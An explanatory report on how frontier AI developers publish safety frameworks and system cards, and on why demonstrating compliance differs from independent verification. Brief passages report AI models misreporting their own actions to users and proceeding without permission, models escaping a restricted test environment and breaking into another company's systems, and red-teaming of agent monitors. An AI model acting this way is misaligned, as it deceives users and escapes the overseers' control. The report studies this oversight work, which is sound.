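# Demonstrated Compliance and Verified Safety Practice at Frontier AI Developers

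## What frontier AI developers publish about safety

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or could act in ways nobody intended. The companies publish documents to show that they are managing these risks. These include policies on what to test for, reports of test results, arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable and, increasingly, the findings of outside auditors.

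A company's statement that it followed its safety policy gives outsiders some reason to believe it did, because a company that lies about its own conduct risks its reputation and, in some places, a fine. But the company also chooses what to disclose, and most readers have no way to verify what it says.

### The parties and the information gap

A developer's staff have most of the relevant knowledge because they train the model, decide how hard to test it, read the results and run the safeguards. Executives and directors depend on what staff report to them. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. The company adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This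 account does not show how often either body has reviewed a decision or changed one.

Access varies widely among people outside the company. Some evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, test models or study developers' policies. Governments can sometimes see more than other outsiders. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that by May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with five developers. Developers often gave the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Customers, investors and insurers mostly rely on published material and whatever else they can negotiate, while the public has the published material and the product.

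Officials do not automatically publish what they learn. In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what thresholds applied.

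The information gap is the difference between what the people who carry out a safety policy know and what everyone else can find out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found commitments too vague for a reader to determine whether the companies had kept them.

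Outsiders rely heavily on companies to disclose their safety decisions. In October 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI disclosed the reasons itself. If it hadn't, outsiders would have noticed only that no new model appeared.

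Experts can gain inside access by joining a developer, and many have. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, says that their incentives shift when they do, and compares the moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they police. For example, by the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and another to the state agency that receives developers' incident reports, and a member of its advisory group had moved to OpenAI.

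### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a policy that a developer writes and publishes, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters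 a thief would need to copy it), adds safeguards against misuse, or stops developing or deploying the model.

METR counts nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks, including how thoroughly and how often to test, who oversees the policy and how the company may revise it. All twelve cover deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

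Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes quickly, so a claim to have followed "our policy" means little without a version and a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 onwards, five of them from 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

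Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a particular model. The developer's staff write the card, which describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they put in place. California requires large developers to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A system card that includes the required information meets this duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for a comparable Model Report. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which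 grades nine companies on safety, quotes some of the Model Report's contents: the principles the developer wants the model to follow, the topics the model should refuse, and the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models or practices is acceptable. It has to connect test results to that conclusion, whereas a system card may list results and leave the reader to judge them. Engineers in other safety-critical fields call such a structured argument a safety case, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases for its own models. Some risk reports cover models that only employees use, and these reports may never be published. Meta has undertaken to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and, in the Future of Life Institute's wording,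 to give authorities a summary "as appropriate". Large developers covered by California's law must send summaries of such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

An audit report comes from a qualified party outside the company, which examines evidence systematically and states a conclusion about claims or standards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier developers examine non-public information on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The report would set out the audit's scope, how much confidence it supports, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text, and everyone else would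 receive a summary or a redacted version. This is largely a design for the future, because when they wrote in January 2026, most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products anyone could use.

### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, three were available, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

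On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included Zhipu AI of China. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and to explain when a severe risk would be intolerable. If no mitigation could keep the risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

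The commitments were voluntary. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI supported them and expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them but thought regulation would have to follow.

Four more organisations signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The March 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements* listed twelve published frameworks, and the December 2025 edition listed the same twelve developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least twelve in November 2025. The other eight signatories had not fully done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published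 a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Those are the latest industry-wide counts. The Future of Life Institute has more recent evidence on nine leading companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine have a published framework.

| Developer | Published safety framework | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed |
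| Google DeepMind | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | Signed | Declined |
| xAI | Yes | Signed | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | Signed | No public stance |
| Mistral | No | Signed | Signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not signed | No public stance |
| DeepSeek | No | Not signed | No public stance |

The same index records how far companies have put their frameworks into practice, but the information gap affects the index too. It lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey.

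Meanwhile, state legislators began to require developers to publish safety information. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York passed a similar law that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to also require annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

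### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that documented accountability can replace independent verification. On this view, nobody needs to inspect a developer on the public's behalf if it publishes its framework, reports on each model and declares that it followed its policy, and if the law punishes false declarations. Critics reply that such documents demonstrate compliance using evidence the developer chose, and that verifying compliance is a separate job for an independent party.

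People who have studied SB 53 describe it quite differently. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a light-touch approach, with "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability", which is close to the substitution claim. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". Ziosi and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies should gain the power to check what they claim. They call this arrangement "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out.

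Other governments are adding their own checks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has launched a university-based centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review the frameworks companies submit. California unveiled proposals in November 2026 that include independent monitors for AI developers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

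Among researchers, Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for outside checks. They argue that publishing more cannot settle whether a company deserves trust, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They add that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Several of them belong to organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to examine their argument closely but not to dismiss it.

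Developers disagree about who should oversee AI safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a US-backed industry standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Stated positions do not always predict what companies will agree to. President Trump also thinks AI firms should police themselves, yet in September he and six companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

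## Ensuring, demonstrating and verifying compliance

The term "compliance" covers three different activities. A developer ensures compliance by arranging people, processes and technical controls so that it keeps a commitment. It demonstrates compliance by selecting evidence that it kept the commitment and presenting that evidence to others. An independent party verifies compliance by checking whether the developer kept the commitment, using evidence the developer did not select.

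Ensuring, demonstrating and verifying compliance can each happen without the others. A company can keep a promise and tell nobody, or publish a persuasive account of a promise it broke. An inspector can verify compliance equally well whether they find that the company kept its promise or broke it.

### The example of biological testing

A developer might promise that "we test every model for biological risk before release". The test might measure how much a model helps a person with little training plan how to produce a pathogen.

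The company's own staff are responsible for ensuring compliance. Their most direct tool is a release gate, a control in the deployment software that stops a model from reaching customers until the software finds a record of a completed test. Test records, sign-offs and the gate's log provide evidence for the managers and directors who need to know that the control works. A gate can fail without anyone lying. An executive may override it to meet a launch date, the software may check only that somebody ticked a box, or engineers may label a release a minor update, which lets it skip the gate.

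The company demonstrates compliance in the system card, which describes the test and its result to customers, regulators and the public. The staff who write the card decide which runs to include and how much detail to give. They could mislead readers by writing something false or by leaving out a bad result. Even thorough testing could fail to convince anyone if they write too little about it. Because each card covers only one model and the company's promise covers all of them, a reader could study every careful, honest card the company had published and still not know whether it had released some version untested.

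To verify a developer's promise to test every model before release, an outsider would use deployment logs to compile a complete list of releases and look for an earlier test record for each one. Starting from the test records would miss any untested models. The outsider would then rerun some of the tests on the same model versions to check whether the recorded results are genuine.

The chance of catching invented results depends on the size of that sample. Suppose a company released 40 versions in a year and invented the results for two of them. An outsider who reran ten tests, chosen at random, would miss both about 56% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take 27 reruns. Matching records is practical for all 40 releases, but rerunning every test may not be.

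Verification fails when an outside reviewer can't get the logs, lacks the skill to read them or has a reason to please the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

Very little outside work on frontier AI looks like this yet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) says that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through a software interface before release. Such tests can show what one model can do, but not whether the company tests all its models. METR went further in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Checking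 the biological promise would require a similar degree of access, but to different records.

### Accountability in data protection law

In European data protection law, the duties to ensure and to demonstrate compliance together make up the principle of accountability. The wording goes back to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010). The Working Party, which advised the EU on privacy, thought that organisations often failed to turn legal principles into concrete internal practice. It proposed a new article for data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. The article would require them to take appropriate and effective measures to ensure that they complied with the law, and to demonstrate their compliance to the regulator on request.

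The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, keeps both duties. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them (official text, EUR-Lex). Article 24, *Responsibility of the controller*, requires measures "to ensure and to be able to demonstrate" that the controller processes data lawfully.

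The Working Party wrote that a controller could put measures in place, check them and still break the law, so accountability should not create a legal presumption of compliance. But it expected organisations with robust programmes to break the law less often, and suggested that regulators could take such programmes into account when setting penalties. It also wanted controllers to check that their measures "not only exist on paper" but work in practice, for example through internal or external audits.

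The GDPR leaves independent checking to public regulators, and the organisation being examined does not control the timing or the questions. Article 58 allows each regulator to demand information, carry out audits, obtain all the personal data it needs and enter the controller's premises. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, says it conducts audits "to verify compliance". It chooses whom to audit under an annual plan based on risk, and it can also open an investigation after a complaint or a press report, or on its own initiative.

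The Working Party still expected documents to help regulators decide where to spend their limited time. If a controller couldn't produce its evidence on request, the regulator would also have immediate grounds to act, whether or not the controller had broken any other rule. But the Working Party thought the arrangement could work only if regulators could impose meaningful penalties, including on companies that broke their own binding internal policies. It also wanted regulators to help certify the certifiers, because businesses that certify goods had tended to lower their standards as they competed for customers.

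This precedent gives limited support to the substitution claim. A regulator can inspect only a small share of the organisations it oversees, so in practice most of them mainly ensure and demonstrate compliance, and the system relies on paperwork most of the time. But the paperwork is credible partly because an inspector may check it against the facts. A framework or system card lacks this source of credibility unless somebody has the power to inspect the developer.

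### What counts as verification

Researchers who write about AI define verification in slightly different ways. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, for which evidence and arguments can show how likely it is to be true. This definition doesn't require the mathematical certainty that computer scientists mean by "formal verification".

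The promise to test every model meets this standard, because one untested release would break it. Many promises in safety frameworks don't meet it so easily. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind promising outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promising them "when available and feasible". An inspector with access to every file at these companies would struggle to say what would break such a promise.

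*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that narrow, precise claims are easier to verify, but that the public mostly cares about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. The report also cautions that a verifiable claim won't necessarily be verified, and that even when someone shows a claim is false, the people it affects may lack the power to get anything changed.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets a specific requirement, from assessment, which examines its performance, capabilities or effects on society. In the paper's example, finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a claim that the developer trained the model on a particular dataset is verification. Inspecting the dataset alone can't settle that claim, since the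 developer may have used a different one. A biological test raises the same difficulty, because a genuine test record proves little unless somebody can tie it to the model that customers use.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They use "assessment" for both, which is broader than Reuel and colleagues' use of the word. The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would combine verification and evaluation.

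In the biological example, evaluation measures how much a model helps a novice. Verification establishes whether the company took that measurement before release, which is a yes-or-no question. The two overlap when an outsider reruns a test to check a recorded result. Neither settles whether the test was good enough to contain the risk, which is a question of adequacy rather than compliance.

Not all of these definitions require an outsider. Reuel and colleagues count developers among those who can verify claims, and a developer can check its own records. But the dispute over safety documents is about whether the public should take the developer's word, and a developer can't settle that by checking itself. Settling that dispute requires someone independent of the company and evidence the company did not choose.

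The second condition can be met even though the developer creates almost all the relevant evidence, because creating evidence is different from selecting it. The developer owns the logs, employs the witnesses and stores the models, but it keeps many records for reasons unrelated to safety claims, and an outsider can compare them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that an auditor compare the computing power available to a company with the amount it reported using on a project. A large difference could point to work the company hadn't disclosed. Faking a document is much harder when it has to agree with the deployment logs, the computing records and the memories of staff.

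A determined company might still manage it, so verification is also a matter of degree. The proposed assurance levels rank audits by how much the auditor still takes on trust.

### Hard cases

Real situations often fall between the definitions. The table applies them to the promise to test every model for biological risk before release.

| Situation | Did the company keep the promise? | What has it demonstrated? | Has anyone verified it? |
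|---|---|---|---|
| Staff run the test, and the company publishes nothing | Yes, for that model | Nothing | No |
| The card reports a test of an earlier version | Depends on whether the released version counts as a new model | That it tested the earlier version | No |
| An outside reviewer sees only files the company picked | Unknown | Compliance, to the reviewer | No |
| An internal auditor checks the logs and reports to the board | The board has good grounds for a view | Nothing to outsiders, unless it publishes the findings | Not for outsiders |
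| A government inspector checks every release and keeps the result secret | The inspector knows | Nothing to the public | Yes, for the government only |
| An independent outsider checks every release and publishes that one had no test | No | Perhaps the opposite, in its cards | Yes |

An unpublished test protects the public as well as a published one if the company acts on the result. But outsiders cannot tell that the test took place, so the company gets no credit for it. This gives careful companies a reason to publish more.

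The card that reports an earlier version is harder to judge. Developers often keep training or adjusting a model after the main tests, and a small change may make no difference to biological risk. Whether the company broke its promise depends on what it meant by "model", and a framework may not define the word precisely enough to tell. The card might mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. To notice this, a reader would need exact identifiers for the version staff tested and the version on sale, and some reason to trust both. According to Reuel and colleagues, verifying that a company deployed the same version an auditor examined is an open technical problem. They also point out that companies often replace commercial models without telling users.

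A review based on files the company selected is demonstration to a small audience, not verification. Even if the reviewer is honest, expert and financially independent, the company could have withheld the one file that mattered. The review may still be useful, since an expert can spot errors and contradictions that the public would miss. Charnock and colleagues propose a rule that would move such reviews towards verification. Developers would have to give evaluators any further information they requested, or tell them the specific reason for refusing.

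In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators saw far more than a reader of a system card would. But Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, so they still depended on OpenAI on those points. They also had too much material to read in the time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

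When a government inspects a company's records in secret, officials can act on what they find, but customers and voters have to trust the officials instead of the company. That may be reasonable when the details would help somebody build a weapon, but the public still can't check the company's compliance for itself.

### Internal audit and the three lines model

The internal auditor is the most instructive of these cases because the job is to check on the rest of the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

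Its role comes from the Three Lines Model, a widely used scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk:

- The first line provides the product and has ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. At a frontier developer, this would include the researchers who train a model and the staff who release it.
- The second line supports the first with specialist expertise, and also monitors and challenges it. A safety team that designs the biological test and runs the release gate would fit here.
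- The third line is internal audit. It stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the company's controls work. An auditor might count how often executives overrode the gate and ask what reasons they gave.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is mostly correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

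AI developers have been slow to adopt internal audit. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett observed that medium-sized research labs usually had no internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about whether developers followed their safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice gives its signatories a reason to change this, because it requires them to assign responsibility for assurance about their management of systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can decide who provides the assurance.

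An internal audit team would also have to decide what to examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance, which includes release gates. Rerunning the biological test is an audit of the model, which requires scarce specialists and produces findings that quickly become outdated. Auditing the release gate costs less, and the findings stay relevant longer because companies change their decision procedures less often than their models. But a company can follow its release procedure perfectly and still approve a model based on a bad test, so a company that wants to ensure compliance needs both kinds of audit.

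Internal audits do not allow outsiders to verify compliance. The auditors report their findings to the board, and the public learns only what the company decides to publish. The auditors also depend on the company for their jobs, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them. Even a well-informed board may not share the public's interests, because directors might accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

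Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit solves only part of this. Gomez and colleagues expect such a firm to raise fewer doubts about independence than an in-house team, but also to expose sensitive information to more people. If the firm reports only to the board, outsiders still have to rely on the company's account of the findings.

Internal auditors have far more access than most outsiders. An outside verifier could therefore save a great deal of time by using internal audit files, as long as the verifier chose which files to open and tested some of the findings directly. The Three Lines Model already provides for outside verifiers, placing third-party auditors and supervisory authorities outside all three lines. Schuett describes them as "even more independent" than internal audit.

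## Safety frameworks and the difference between compliance and adequacy

A developer writes its own safety framework, interprets it, and can change it. In construction, by contrast, a public authority writes the building code, a builder follows it, and an inspector decides whether the finished building meets it.

A compliance review of a framework can only measure a developer against promises it chose to make. An adequacy review assesses whether those promises, and how the developer carries them out, are good enough to contain the risk. Passing both reviews doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

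### Followed, good enough and safe

In December 2025, xAI's framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of how often models lie, before it could be deployed. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed. An inspector could have confirmed that xAI met this condition, but the public would still have learned almost nothing about whether the model was honest enough to release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, quotes the condition and notes that xAI had replaced it with a qualitative one by June 2026.

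Some frameworks also let developers lower their safety requirements in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards and still comply, although its own model would be no less dangerous than before.

Even a good framework that everyone follows leaves some risk. Suppose ten developers each keep the chance of a severe incident to 1% a year, a level the public accepts. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident over ten years is about 63%. An incident wouldn't prove that any company had cheated or that any framework was badly designed. A year without an incident wouldn't prove much either, since a company could skip all its tests and release a model that happened to lack dangerous abilities.

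The three questions also require different evidence. Test records and deployment logs can settle many questions of compliance. Judging adequacy requires expertise on the threat, such as knowing how much help a novice would need to make a pathogen, and evidence that the safeguards work against people who try to defeat them. The outcome partly depends on what attackers, competitors and the models themselves do later.

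### How the frameworks score

Most attempts to judge adequacy from outside have started with the text of the frameworks. In 2024, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, but did not grade any. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by researchers at SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers published the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores so that a company could dispute any of them.

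The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and the ceiling was 75%.

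Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. These gaps affect compliance as well as adequacy, because a company without such roles may not know whether it is following its own policy. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, a reviewer can't judge whether the safeguards are strong enough to meet it.

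The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several of them helped write the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, and a developer might reasonably object to parts of that benchmark. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because each commitment it includes had already been made by at least one competitor.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer that made every promise on the list would score well even if it kept none of them, and one with excellent internal auditors would score badly if it had not promised in writing to employ them.

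The results are also partly out of date, because six of the twelve developers have published new versions of their frameworks since the start of 2026. Nobody appears to have scored the new versions against the 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's index is newer, but it grades safety practices as a whole. Zhu recommends that anyone who scores a framework name the version and score it again after each revision, because otherwise the score may reflect commitments the company has since dropped.

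### Measuring silent revision

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute set out to measure how much of a safety framework's revision a reader could discover from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks except three that could not be retrieved. The collection contains 43 framework files, nine companion documents, and the changelogs, announcements and marked-up texts in which the companies described their changes.

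Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one and then looking for new commitments, which produced 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

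For each material change, the study asks what someone would learn by reading only the company's account. The change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, there are two silent revision rates:

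- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

A vague hint counts as disclosure under the lenient rate but not under the strict rate. A hypothetical revision with five material changes shows the difference.

| Change to the framework | Effect | What the company's account says | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months become tests every six months | Weakened | "We adjusted our testing schedule" | Partially announced |
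| Outside experts "will" test models becomes "may" | Weakened | Nothing | Silent |
| The promise to publish all results disappears | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| Security reviews once a year become twice a year | Strengthened | "We doubled our security reviews" | Announced |
| The company creates a safety committee | Added | "We created a safety committee" | Announced |

The strict rate is (2 + 1) / 5, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 2 / 5, or 40%. Three of the four changes to existing commitments loosened them, but anyone reading only the company's account would think the policy had become stricter.

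Four of the twelve real pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its changes, so they have no silent revision rate. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Their silent revision rate was 64% (252 changes) on the strict measure and 30% (118) on the lenient one. The last column below leaves out newly added commitments.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them |
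|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

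Some of the changes that the developers left out of their changelogs were substantial. Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause scaling or delay deployment if it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. In the second version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI promised in its first framework to keep enabling external research and government access. In the second, it kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covered this change.

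In other cases, developers mentioned a change without saying what it was. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI development. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, when it had halved the minimum frequency of its reviews, from every six months to every twelve.

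Longer accounts were not much better. The strict rate was lower where companies listed more separate changes, but eight pairs are too few to measure this relationship well. The only reliable remedy was a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes too, the share falls to 48%. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% becomes 70%.

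Companies disclosed weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less likely to say how the commitment had changed. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the staff who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

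The weakest part of the study is the coding. Anthropic's model Claude did the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, accepting the rest after a spot check. When three further runs of the model produced different codes, Zhu re-examined the 249 disputed entries. This and a final review cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate evidently depends heavily on what counts as a hint.

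Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with Zhu at 0.92 on the direction of change but only at about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, which is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so the main finding doesn't depend on one model's judgement. But no other person coded the entries independently, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose own policies accounted for 165 of the 392 changes. A check by people, or by another company's model, would make the results more convincing.

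Silent changes also complicate compliance reviews, because a reviewer who has only the latest text will treat the loosened promise as the original one. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label, and one of these replacements changed what the framework covered. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models within scope but kept the label "version 1.1", so the framework now applied only to models that exceeded the current frontier, not to those that matched it.

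### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change what a framework requires by interpreting it, without editing its text. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this level also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so this was also an allegation that OpenAI had broken the law.

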